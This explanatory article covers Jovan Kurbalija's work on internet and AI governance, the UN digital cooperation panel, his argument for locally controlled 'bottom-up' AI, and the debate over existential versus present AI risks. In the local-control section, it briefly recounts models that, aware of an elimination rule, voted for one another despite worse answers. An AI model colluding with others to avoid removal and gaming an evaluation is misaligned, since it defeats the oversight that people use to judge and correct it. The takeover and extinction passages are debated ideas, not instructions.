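# Jovan Kurbalija on AI governance and AI diplomacy

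## Kurbalija's career and the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation

Jovan Kurbalija is a Serbian former diplomat who directs DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, and heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a meeting place for people who work on digital policy there. He has combined computing and diplomacy in his work since 1992, and in recent years he has written a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that communities should build small AI systems from their own knowledge, that talk of human extinction and superintelligence distracts from present harms, and that existing law should hold AI companies to account. He is also active in AI diplomacy, which covers both negotiating international rules for AI and using AI in diplomats' own work.

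Kurbalija's views on AI grew out of a much older debate over who should govern the internet. He took part in that debate from 2004, and in 2018 and 2019 he helped run a UN panel that reopened it for digital technology as a whole.

### From Malta to the Working Group on Internet Governance

According to the author's note in his textbook *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, Kurbalija set up a small unit on computing and diplomacy in 1992 at the Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies, a Maltese training school for diplomats, and the unit became DiploFoundation ten years later. The textbook has been translated into 11 languages, and many universities teach from it, according to Modern Diplomacy's author page, *Jovan Kurbalija*.

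DiploFoundation (Diplo) teaches mostly online, in groups of up to 30 who comment in the margins of a shared lecture text. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 30 certificate courses for that year, from diplomatic law to AI, and an alumni network of more than 7,850 people. Over 800 Mexican diplomats have taken Diplo's courses since 2004, and the Maltese government pays for scholarships for students from small states and developing countries. Many of these people work for foreign ministries that cannot send a specialist to every negotiation. The Geneva Internet Platform holds briefings for diplomats in Geneva, and the Digital Watch observatory tracks digital policy online for the same audience. Diplo also builds some AI tools.

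Kurbalija was a member of the UN Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005. Heads of state and government at the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva had disagreed about whether existing institutions were fit to manage the internet, so they asked the Secretary-General to set up the group to study the matter, according to the group's report. Much of the disagreement concerned US oversight of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

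CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report* quotes the working group's definition of internet governance, which gave governments, the private sector and civil society each a part "in their respective roles". This is the core of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part in making policy alongside governments. The alternative is multilateral governance, in which states negotiate with each other and everyone else is excluded or limited to lobbying. The case for the multistakeholder arrangement is largely practical, since private operators and volunteer engineers run much of the internet and know things that governments do not. The case against it is that large companies can afford to attend every meeting and have an interest in weak rules. The definition's phrase "in their respective roles" did not establish who decides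 when the participants disagree.

The working group could not agree on a single model of oversight either and set out four, the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* reported at the time. Under one, a council of governments would have taken over the American role; another would have required no specific oversight organisation. The members did agree to propose a global forum for dialogue, and the summit's second phase, in Tunis in 2005, created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that is open to all and has no power to make decisions. Kurbalija advised its chairman from 2006 to 2010, according to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*, and later sat on the High Level Multistakeholder Committee for NETmundial, a 2014 conference on the same questions.

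### The panel and its secretariat

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), he set it up because digital technology was changing the world at unprecedented speed while international cooperation remained "unequal to the challenge". He gave the panel nine months to find gaps in policy and research and to propose ways of strengthening cooperation.

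The panel's chairs were Melinda Gates of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Jack Ma, then executive chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 20 members also included Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and worked for Google; Fadi Chehadé, a former head of ICANN; the economist Jean Tirole; Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation; and serving ministers from Norway, Botswana and the United Arab Emirates.

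Kurbalija was Executive Director of the panel's secretariat, a title he shared with Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Both were ex officio members of the panel. The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* describes the secretariat as "co-led" by the two men, so biographies that call Kurbalija the executive director of the panel overstate his position a little. He took leave from Diplo and the Geneva Internet Platform for the job, according to ITIF's *Jovan Kurbalija*. Donors paid for the secretariat, which had offices in New York and Geneva.

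The UN listed the two directors side by side without separate duties, so it is unclear how they divided the work. Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament and had helped set up a national task force on AI, according to Initiatives of Change's *Amandeep Singh Gill*. There is no evidence beyond the directors' backgrounds that Gill was responsible for the passages on AI and Kurbalija for those on internet governance.

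The panel consulted widely despite having little time. It met in New York, Geneva and Helsinki, held online town halls on the first Monday of each month, and organised visits to Silicon Valley, China, India, Kenya, Belgium and Israel, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. An open call in October 2018 drew more than 100 written contributions. Diplo was among the partners in the panel's discussions with African participants.

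The panel's membership drew criticism from the start. Four digital rights groups, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, welcomed the initiative in APC's *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel*. But they thought the panel leaned towards business, had too few members from civil society and drew too heavily on the global North. They worried that some members came from multinationals with a stake in the outcome, and doubted that nine months was enough for so large a mandate. They also saw a risk in leaving out people who had spent years in the internet governance debates, although they conceded that those debates had produced little.

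The UN's list of members supports much of this criticism. Thirteen of the 20 came from the United States, Europe, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Australia. At least six ran, worked for or invested in companies, while only two or three came from civil society organisations in the ordinary sense. In its *Fact Sheet*, the UN explained the selection in general terms, saying that the members were independent experts who served in a personal capacity and that the panel was balanced by gender, origin and age. That does not settle the complaint about companies, since a Google vice president has much the same interests when serving in a personal capacity. The critics got more of what they wanted on consultation, where the panel opened a public call for contributions, as they had asked.

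### The June 2019 report

The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. Its recommendations included affordable internet access for every adult by 2030 and a review of how existing human rights agreements apply to new technologies. It also proposed regional and global "help desks", where governments and others could get advice on digital policy.

One recommendation addressed AI directly, calling it "autonomous intelligent systems". The panel wanted designers to build these systems so that people can explain their decisions and humans remain accountable for their use. Audits and certification schemes would check whether the systems met engineering and ethical standards, which governments and other stakeholders would develop together. The panel also said that machines should not make life-and-death decisions.

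The panel was right to demand both explainability and accountability, because either can exist without the other. A bank can be liable for refusing a loan even if nobody can explain why its software refused it, and a clear explanation may still leave no one liable. The recommendation is weaker on enforcement, since the panel named no auditor or penalty in it and did not specify how full an explanation has to be.

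### Three models of cooperation

The report's last chapter returned to the longest-running argument of Kurbalija's career, over how to organise international digital governance. The panel could not agree on one model in 2019 and offered three as starting points for a consultation that Guterres was to lead. The working group had likewise failed to agree on a single model in 2005, when it offered four. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *4.2 Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation* describes the three models from 2019.

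"IGF Plus" would have rebuilt the existing forum. The panel thought that the IGF produced too few results that anyone could act on and attracted too few governments and businesses, especially from small and developing countries. Under the plan, an Advisory Group would choose a few policy issues to focus on each year, and a Cooperation Accelerator would bring together institutions already working on them. The main novelty was a Policy Incubator, which would first check whether existing norms already covered a reported gap in regulation. If not, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal, hand the proposal to governments or other bodies with the power to adopt it, and then follow how it worked in practice. An Observatory and Help Desk would direct requests for advice to the right organisation. The secretariat would be linked to the Secretary-General's office, and a trust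 fund open to contributions from governments and companies would pay for the plan.

The "distributed co-governance architecture" was modeled on the internet's engineering bodies, including ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards. Anyone concerned with an issue could form a "digital cooperation network" to draft norms on it within a limited time. Permanent support platforms would host these networks and find them resources, and a loose "network of networks" would hold an annual forum and run an exchange where communities could find norms to adopt. Designing norms was to stay separate from enforcing them. The networks would have no authority over anyone, but a government could turn a finished norm into law.

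The panel drew on the law of the sea for its "digital commons architecture", since states have agreed under that law to protect certain resources as a common heritage. Work would be divided into tracks on subjects such as AI in health or agriculture, each led by an organisation such as a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum. A health track, for instance, might have to pool reliable data and agree on privacy measures and common technical standards before AI could help, and other tracks could then reuse its lessons. An annual meeting with a small UN secretariat would collect these lessons and issue guidance, but would not make rules.

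None of these bodies could have bound a state. The UN had promised in a fact sheet the previous year that the panel would respect the prerogatives of states and industry and would not seek new structures or treaties. The panel avoided treaties, but it seems to have proposed new structures in the chapter.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raised roughly that objection. In a critique published soon after the report, it asked why a Cooperation Accelerator would succeed where the IGF's existing coalitions, which had much the same task, had not. It also argued that closer ties to the UN would make the IGF more governmental. The group liked the distributed model's idea of collecting norms, but thought a research group could do this and saw no incentive for anyone to join a network that the UN had recommended from above. It saw little reason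 for internet engineers to use the commons model, because they already had open places to develop standards.

A column that APC published in 2019 was kinder about the panel. The columnist liked that it included outsiders and tried to get past stale disputes, but thought that only participants with large resources would be able to navigate such complicated mechanisms. This may be the more damaging criticism, since the panel had itself named the absence of small and developing countries as a gap, and the help desks were its main remedy.

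Kurbalija discussed the report on 19 June 2019 at EuroDIG, a European meeting on internet governance. Digital Watch, an observatory he normally heads, covered the discussion in *Digital cooperation* (2019), so the account is probably a fair record of what he said but is unlikely to include criticism of him. He said that multilateral and multistakeholder approaches complement each other and should not be treated as a dichotomy. Asked whether the IGF might become a decision-making body, he said that policy-making had to become more agile, but it remained to be seen whether IGF Plus or another forum would do this. He called the help desks the "lowest hanging fruit".

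These remarks are the most reliable evidence of his own position in this period, because the report was the work of the whole panel and the UN does not attribute any passage to a particular drafter. The help desks resemble what Diplo and Digital Watch had been doing for years, but that does not prove he wrote that part of the report. His claim that the two approaches are complementary holds well enough while a forum only discusses issues. Making a decision requires someone to have final authority, and in all three models that was still the governments and other bodies with authority to adopt rules.

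### From the Roadmap to the Global Digital Compact

A June 2019 column in World Politics Review described the report's findings as "apt to fall on deaf ears" in a world increasingly divided over technology. But more than 100 states and organisations commented or volunteered for the UN follow-up, and participants discussed the recommendations in eight online round tables, including one on AI. Guterres used the results in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of 11 June 2020, which called for global cooperation on AI that is trustworthy, safe and based on human rights.

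The Roadmap reopened the old dispute over which of the three models to choose. It proposed a "strategic and empowered" high-level body with members from several stakeholder groups. In 2021 more than 170 civil society organisations asked Guterres to drop the proposal. They feared that private money would fund the body and that the largest technology companies would end up governing themselves, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech*. But another civil society coalition had congratulated Guterres on both the panel's report and the Roadmap in an October 2020 letter that APC published.

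The panel had also wanted the UN to mark its 75th anniversary, in 2020, with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation". The nearest equivalent came four years late, in September 2024, when member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims and commitments on digital technology. By then Gill, Kurbalija's former co-director, was the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, a post that the panel had anticipated in its recommendations. In July 2024, while governments were still negotiating the Compact, people who had helped to build the internet and the web protested to Gill and Guterres in *Open Letter from IETF Re: Global Digital Compact* (2024). They complained that states were writing the Compact among themselves and had given the technical community only weak ways to take part. They feared that governments would have too much influence, whereas the civil society groups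 of 2021 had been worried about companies.

None of the three models was created as the panel had proposed. The Internet Governance Project had predicted that the report would probably have no impact on internet governance, and it was nearly right about the models. Through the wider process, however, governments committed in the Compact to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) scheduled to open in Geneva in July 2026.

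## Building AI locally and keeping control of knowledge

While governments were working towards the Global Digital Compact, Kurbalija was promoting bottom-up AI, which needs no international agreement. He uses the term for AI that a person, organisation or community builds from its own knowledge and runs under its own control. He published "The case for bottom-up AI" in Al Jazeera in June 2023, and he and Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's Director of Knowledge, presented the idea at the IGF in Kyoto later that year. He returned to it in January 2026 in a webinar of forecasts for the year.

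### The argument

Kurbalija begins by distinguishing data from knowledge. In the webinar, which Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026) records in full, he called data "just ingredients". He sees knowledge as the insights and judgements that people form in work and discussion. He said, for example, that if someone in the webinar had switched on an AI summariser, the company behind it would have captured the participants' reflections as well as their data.

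In Kyoto, Kurbalija recalled how Google and Facebook had turned people's use of the internet into a commodity about ten years earlier. He said the same thing was now starting "on much higher level with knowledge", according to the IGF's published captions. He thinks this gives the companies that end up holding the knowledge power over everyone else. In 2026 he said that the main issue was whether the people who own and develop AI would rule the rest.

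Kurbalija also wants communities to write down their own traditions on family, happiness and the relation between individual and group, so that AI does not draw on European thought alone. In Kyoto, a Brazilian participant asked whether anyone was using AI to preserve the culture of small communities. He replied that he knew of no initiative doing this. Open-source tools made it technically easy, he said, but it was hard to organise because people would have to change their habits.

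Kurbalija concludes that local AI is "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable". He argues on ethical grounds that people should be able to keep their knowledge and choose what to share. The technical claim depends on open-weight models (he usually says "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download, and on the idea that a little good data can replace a lot of poor data. Diplo (2024) drew the same contrast in slides for a session on AI with the African Union, and predicted that privacy and intellectual property would soon limit the supply of data for large models.

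Diplo gets its good data from annotation. One colleague highlights a passage in an article and asks a question about it, and another answers in the margin. The exchange records which passages mattered to them and why. Diplo's online courses work the same way, so teaching also produces annotated text.

Kurbalija thinks the critical question about a personal AI on a phone is whether it connects to a central system. If it does, he said, the owner passes knowledge to somebody else, as Fitbit wearers do with their health data. Where people cannot build their own AI, he would settle for common standards that let them move their work between providers, so that they do not get stuck with one provider as they did on social media.

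The weakest step in this argument is the inference that captured knowledge is lost. A ministry that gives a policy paper to a chatbot still has the paper, though it may lose confidentiality, the advantage of exclusive knowledge, or eventually the habit of working things out for itself. A local model helps with confidentiality, and so does a contract that forbids the provider to keep or train on the ministry's text, if the ministry trusts the provider. Neither preserves the habit, because an official who hands all drafting to a local model gets just as little practice. Local AI also doesn't protect knowledge that its owner publishes. Diplo shares its work openly, and Kurbalija admitted in Kyoto that he was nervous about contributing it to OpenAI or Google by doing so.

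### "Techno-slavery" and the right to be imperfect

The webinar's moderator asked about "techno-feudalism", the idea that technology companies have become something like feudal lords. Kurbalija thought the risk was worse and called it "techno-slavery". He said peasants under feudalism had some agency, whereas slavery means "not having the right to make a choice". People who pass all their knowledge to large systems could end up in that position, he said, though he added that he did not want to be alarmist.

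"Slavery" is still too strong a word for most of what Kurbalija describes. Unlike a slave, a chatbot user can leave by closing the account and, as Kurbalija points out, has other models to turn to. His best example is about dependence. A man in Serbia had built a business on YouTube, the company removed his channel and ignored him, and his government could not help. "Slavery" might fit better if an employer or a state imposed an AI system on people who could not refuse it, but he did not give such a case.

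Kurbalija proposes a right to be "humanly imperfect". In Kyoto, he argued that people cannot beat machines at optimisation, so they should protect some room for laziness, reflection, art and mistakes. He pointed out that people with plenty of spare time invented many modern sports during the British Empire, and he showed a video of himself at a Belgrade flea market, where he was looking for human abilities that machines lack. In 2026 he complained that human rights groups kept repeating speeches about bias and ethics while neglecting education, knowledge and the right not to be optimised. Local AI is relevant to this right because people who control their own system can decide how much of their lives to automate.

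The right to imperfection is so far more of an ideal than a right. Kurbalija has not specified who would have to respect it or what would count as a breach. He did not propose, for example, rules against employers using software to measure every minute of a worker's day. A Kenyan participant in Kyoto who works on digital accessibility asked how AI trained on data that developers consider normal can work for people with disabilities, who may not fit that norm. Kurbalija mentioned useful tools such as automatic transcription, urged communities to press bodies like the UN, and said that AI should remain a tool. He did not explain how a system should treat people who differ from its training data, which is probably where a right to imperfection would matter most.

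### Schools before hardware

Kurbalija thinks countries with little AI of their own are not necessarily losing. If he were prime minister of "Ruritania", an imaginary small country, he would spend more on schools, preserving local knowledge and open-source platforms. He would not worry about lacking a national large language model, since many already exist and even Apple had slowed work on its own. He thinks a slow start could help a country if it led to investment in the right things.

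Kurbalija's view of national models is well founded, because a small country gains little from paying to train a model it can download. Apple is a poor comparison, though, because it can afford to buy whatever it decides not to build.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* supports about half of Kurbalija's advice. The bank names four foundations for AI: connectivity, computing power, context (which includes training data) and competencies. His priorities match the last two. According to a summary of the report by RCC, a communications organisation of post-Soviet states, poorer countries are also turning to "small AI", which runs on ordinary devices such as phones and helps with farming, health care and education. But the bank counts energy as part of connectivity, and a school without reliable electricity cannot run even a small model. It makes sense to put schools before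 data centres, but not before power lines and basic devices, because the local AI he wants depends on them.

### What it takes to run a model locally

Memory is usually the first obstacle. A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that its developers set through training, and a computer has to hold all of them to run the model at a reasonable speed. The calculation is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

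Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, which makes the model a little less accurate and four times smaller. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB of memory, which fits on an ordinary laptop and many phones. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. Both need some extra memory for the text they are processing.

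Some machines fall in between. *Are Small Language Models the New AI Default?*, a personal newsletter by saranfn, lists a desktop computer from the chipmaker Nvidia that went on sale in October 2025 for $3,999. It has 128 GB of memory and runs models of up to 200 billion parameters. This fits the formula, since 200 billion parameters take up 100 GB at 4 bits each. The newsletter also mentions an Apple computer with up to 512 GB that can run a compressed model of 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters would leave that computer only 12 GB for everything else. So Kurbalija is right that many institutions can afford the hardware for a small or medium-sized model.

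An organisation can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of training a model on its own documents. Software cuts the documents into short passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these lists in a database. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The organisation keeps the database and can replace the model. But if the model runs on another company's server, the software sends the passages there with every question.

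Local control also lets owners see what goes wrong and fix it, an advantage Kurbalija mentions less often. *AI as commons*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes how the YouTuber PewDiePie had several models vote on each other's answers and eliminated any that kept failing to win votes. The models had information about this rule, and they began to vote for one another even when that produced worse answers. He replaced them with simpler models and the problem went away. This is only one anecdote, but a customer of a central system could hardly have done the same.

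### What Diplo has built

Diplo's system, DiploAI, uses RAG. It draws on more than 20 years of the organisation's articles, blogs and internal annotations and links each answer to its sources, according to *Part 4*, a Diplo blog post about its AI course. Kurbalija said in 2026 that Diplo also ran small models on its own servers.

By 2023 the team was using the system in several ways. At a summer school that year, 25 students negotiated a mock version of the Global Digital Compact, and each delegation had an AI adviser that used policy documents and governments' real submissions. Teleanu said that the students found the advisers useful for refining their language and learned not to rely on them blindly. Diplo also processed the speeches at the UN General Assembly so that users could ask what each country had said about a subject. Kurbalija thinks this helps small states, which may have only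 three diplomats in Geneva. In 2024 the team produced more than 120 session reports from a single UN trade conference, according to DiploFoundation's annual report.

The quality of these reports is uneven. Diplo warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect*, DiploAI's automatic report on the Kyoto session. The report credits the audience with the argument that small civil society groups could use AI to have a large impact, but in the IGF's captions Kurbalija makes this argument in reply to a question. The summary that Digital Watch published with the 2026 webinar also misattributes to the moderator a remark about students and critical thinking that Kurbalija makes in the transcript. Such errors matter in diplomacy because readers need to know who took which position.

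For a World Trade Organization meeting in Yaoundé, Diplo staff created a first version of an AI assistant in a few minutes by voice chat and connected it to DiploAI within hours. They concluded in Digital Watch's *14th WTO Ministerial Meeting* that such a tool needs months of work to become really useful. For most communities, this labour is likely to cost more than the computer.

Diplo also still depends on outside companies. Kurbalija said in the webinar that it had close to 500 API connections, though he admitted the count was vague. An API is an interface that lets one program use another, often on a different company's servers. He called these connections a huge vulnerability because attackers could use them as back doors and much of the digital industry would collapse if someone cut them. He did not say how many of Diplo's connections lead to language models or what information passes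 through them, so it is unclear from the figure how much knowledge leaves the organisation.

In *Part 3* of the same blog series, Lamprecht explains that DiploAI lets people switch between language models "at the click of a mouse", and concludes that they keep ownership and control. Switching protects them from being tied to one supplier, but it does not keep their text private unless the chosen model runs locally. The later post describes using Google's Gemini to polish a paragraph because it was easier, and acknowledges giving away some knowledge in return. If people taking Diplo's own course make this trade, a busy ministry probably will too.

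Diplo launched its AI Apprenticeship course in 2024 and modelled it on Swiss vocational training. Participants learn about AI by building an assistant on a subject they know well, so that they can check its answers. They choose documents, split them into passages, write instructions, select a language model and refine the result. Kurbalija says that a first version takes five minutes and a good one at least two months. According to Diplo's *AI Apprenticeship online course*, the course has four modules over nine weeks, takes four to six hours a week and costs €990. Diplo offers a limited number of partial scholarships to diplomats and other professionals from developing countries. Digital Watch's *AI apprenticeships and short courses advance online learning* reports that Diplo ran the course three times in 2025, once for international organisations in Geneva. The participants are mostly professionals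 in institutions, with little sign yet of the villages and small cultures that Kurbalija talked about in Kyoto.

### Is a small model enough?

Over Christmas 2025 Kurbalija analysed his blogs, emails and other texts. He found that he used 3,000 to 4,000 different words and about 30 ways of framing an issue, such as zooming in and out. He guessed that most people use no more than 50 such framings. He therefore asked why he needed an enormous AI platform when a small one could extend his thinking.

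He has not published the texts, the counting method or the list of framings, so nobody can check the figures. Even if they are right, they only weakly support his conclusion, because vocabulary takes up little of a language model. If a model stores each word as a list of 4,096 numbers, a common length for models with 8 billion parameters, then 4,000 words need about 16 million parameters, or 0.2% of the total. Most of the other parameters relate to how words combine and to information about the world learned in training.

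The count also covers only what Kurbalija writes, but an assistant has to understand what other people write, including treaties, statistics and speeches in languages he may not know.

He could still be right that a small model is enough for much of his work. Finding and summarising a passage in Diplo's course materials is far easier than planning a negotiation or checking a legal argument. Diplo would get much better evidence than the size of his vocabulary if it gave the same recordings to a small local model and a leading commercial one, then counted the errors in each report, including remarks assigned to the wrong speaker.

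### The 80/20 claim

Kurbalija's other argument against large systems is what he calls the "AI Pareto paradox". He claims that 80% of AI investment, mainly in hardware, brings 20% of the impact, while the remaining 20% brings 80%. He would rather see money go to knowledge, skills and changes in how organisations work.

He gave no figures for either side and did not define impact. The claim implies that a dollar in the productive fifth has 16 times the impact of a dollar in the rest. The numbers seem to come from the 80/20 rule rather than from any measurement of AI. He called the results of hardware spending "marginal improvements", which does not fit how much AI systems improved in 2026.

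A deeper problem with dividing up the impact is that DiploAI depends on both kinds of investment. Diplo's good documents and trained staff make it useful, but it would not work without a language model that another organisation trained on expensive hardware. Even open-weight models result from the kind of spending that Kurbalija considers wasteful. His more modest point is reasonable. An organisation that already has access to a good model may gain more from sorting its archive and training its staff than from paying for a slightly better model. But this is advice for users of AI, and it does not show that the industry as a whole invests too much in hardware.

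### Costs, open-weight models and security

Hardware prices are better evidence for Kurbalija's view. According to saranfn, a $1,999 desktop computer with AMD chips does much of the same work as the Nvidia machine. A leading 2026 phone can produce more than 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, faster than anyone reads. So "financially affordable" is a fair description of running a small model. But a subscription to a central service may still be cheaper for light use, so price alone is not a reason to run a model locally.

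The same newsletter also cites a 2026 report by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, which found that 92.5% of downloads were of models with under 1 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model needs only about half a gigabyte at 4 bits per parameter. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since software can fetch the same model repeatedly. Many models this small only sort or search text, so the figure does not show that they can do the drafting and analysis Kurbalija has in mind.

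His own evidence for open models in the webinar was mostly political. He cited the wave of Chinese releases in 2025 (including DeepSeek's), the US administration's push for open source that August, and the EU's hope that open source would make it less dependent on others. This backing makes communities more likely to have good models to download, at least while the governments remain interested.

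However, the most capable open-weight models generally do not fit on a laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so it needs the 500 GB calculated above. A community with one good desktop computer has to accept a weaker model or rent a server, and renting means relying on an outside company again.

Few communities train their own language model. Kurbalija said in 2023 that training large models took so much hardware that one could "forget garage, forget bottom up". Bottom-up AI therefore usually means local documents and local control on top of a model that a company such as Meta or DeepSeek has trained. Nobody can take back a model that a community has already downloaded, so this arrangement still makes the community more independent. But the community has no say in how the company trains the next model or whether it releases the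 weights.

Attackers can also download open-weight models, and the developer cannot switch off their copies the way a commercial provider can close an account when it detects abuse. Local AI would remove some of the API connections that worry Kurbalija. But an organisation that runs AI on its own server has to secure that server itself, and the small ministries and civil society groups he wants to help often have no one to do it.

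## AI risks, hype and his forecasts for 2026

Kurbalija argues for local AI because he fears that a few companies will end up holding everyone's knowledge. In 2023 much of the public debate was about a different fear, that advanced AI could end humanity. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Kurbalija complained in *How can we deal with AI risks?* that the most distant risks were getting most of the attention.

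### Three kinds of risk

He sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive and how well people understand them.

| Category | His examples | Tools he suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Short term, "known knowns" | Job losses, threats to data and intellectual property, loss of human agency, mass-produced fakes, misuse in education, new cyber threats | Mostly existing regulation, with more effort behind it |
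| Mid term, "known unknowns" | A few big companies controlling AI knowledge, perhaps within 5 to 10 years | Antitrust and competition law, protection of data and intellectual property |
| Long term, "unknown unknowns" | AI turning "from servant to master", human extinction | No dedicated tool, though he would borrow scenario building and precaution from climate policy |

The examples are clearer than the labels. An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody has thought of, but Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people have worried about machines dominating humanity since at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler raised the concern. Extinction is a known danger of unknown likelihood, which makes it a known unknown, like monopoly.

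The timescales overlap as well. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, expected in 2023 that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within 5 to 20 years. If Hinton was right, Kurbalija's long-term risk could arrive at the same time as his mid-term one. Precaution means acting against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Applied to extinction, it would justify much of the early attention that Kurbalija thought excessive.

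### What the Bletchley Declaration covers

Kurbalija's main example of the imbalance was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had agreed at the UK's AI Safety Summit a week earlier. He wrote that it focused heavily on long-term risks, mentioned short-term ones only in passing and ignored mid-term ones.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) supports about half of this. He was right about his mid-term category, since the declaration contains nothing on monopoly or market power. But it gives more than a passing mention to human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. A full paragraph covers these issues, and the signatories call them "critically important" and affirm the urgency of addressing them. Job losses and intellectual property are missing.

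The rest of the declaration is not really about the distant future either. It does not use the word "extinction". The signatories warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and their main concerns include cybersecurity and disinformation, which Kurbalija himself lists as short-term risks. His complaint is most justified for the plan of action, in which the countries promised to focus their joint work on the risks of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, and made no comparable plan for bias or privacy.

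### Superintelligence as a distraction

By January 2026 Kurbalija had become blunter. In the webinar that Digital Watch recorded, someone asked whether superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, might replace people. He replied that he loved the philosophy but did not think the discussion was important, and compared it to distracting a crying baby. He said that students were already using ChatGPT to write essays and losing the habit of critical thinking, and that employers were cutting jobs and often using AI as an excuse.

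He said superintelligence was possible, though he was "a bit skeptical", and that extinction risk should stay "on the radar". His main concern was whether people would be "ruled by people who own and develop AI", rather than by AI itself.

Others have made the political side of this argument more fully. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, argues that predictions of superintelligence shift debate "from material power to imagined futures" and drown out people whom algorithms already harm. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company loses nothing by funding research on extinction, because either the disaster never comes or profits stop mattering. They contrast this with rules on discrimination or working conditions, which would cost the company money now.

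### Does distant risk crowd out present risk?

The claim that they compete has a name in the academic literature, the Distraction Argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it from newspaper articles and interviews so that they could test each step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
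- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

A further premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, but they thought this was due more to ChatGPT's success than to fear. Executives had long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

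The paper found the argument "largely unsupported". It accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do little to keep a powerful system under control. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper does not come from a neutral source. However, it lays out its reasoning step by step, so readers can check it.

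Some of their evidence comes from Grunewald's 2023 analysis, *Attention on existential risk from AI*. It found that searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The items about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation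 or job losses.

One result was consistent with Kurbalija's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

However, Kurbalija worries mostly about what summits, governments and the media do, and a survey taken just after people have read some headlines can't settle that concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, makes the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Müller and Spielkamp cite funding figures, including the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. That is a lot for a small field,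 but it would count as diversion only if the donors would otherwise have funded work on present harms, and they may well not have.

Müller and Spielkamp have a better argument about method. If someone multiplies even a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present harm. This is a fair objection to people who set priorities that way, but it does not apply to Brauner and Chan, who helped organise the 2023 extinction statement and want governments to act on both kinds of risk.

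Brauner and Chan argue that AI's present harms and future risks have the same causes. Developers do not know how to make AI do exactly what they intend, and competition rewards them for releasing it too soon. One American health system used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. They fear the same kind of error in systems that run much of the economy. Independent audits would help in both cases.

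They also argue that even if AI smarter than humans is 20 years away, that is not long to build global institutions. Kurbalija's own career supports this, since the Global Digital Compact came 20 years after the UN working group he joined in 2004. Waiting until a risk is immediate would be a poor plan when the system moves that slowly.

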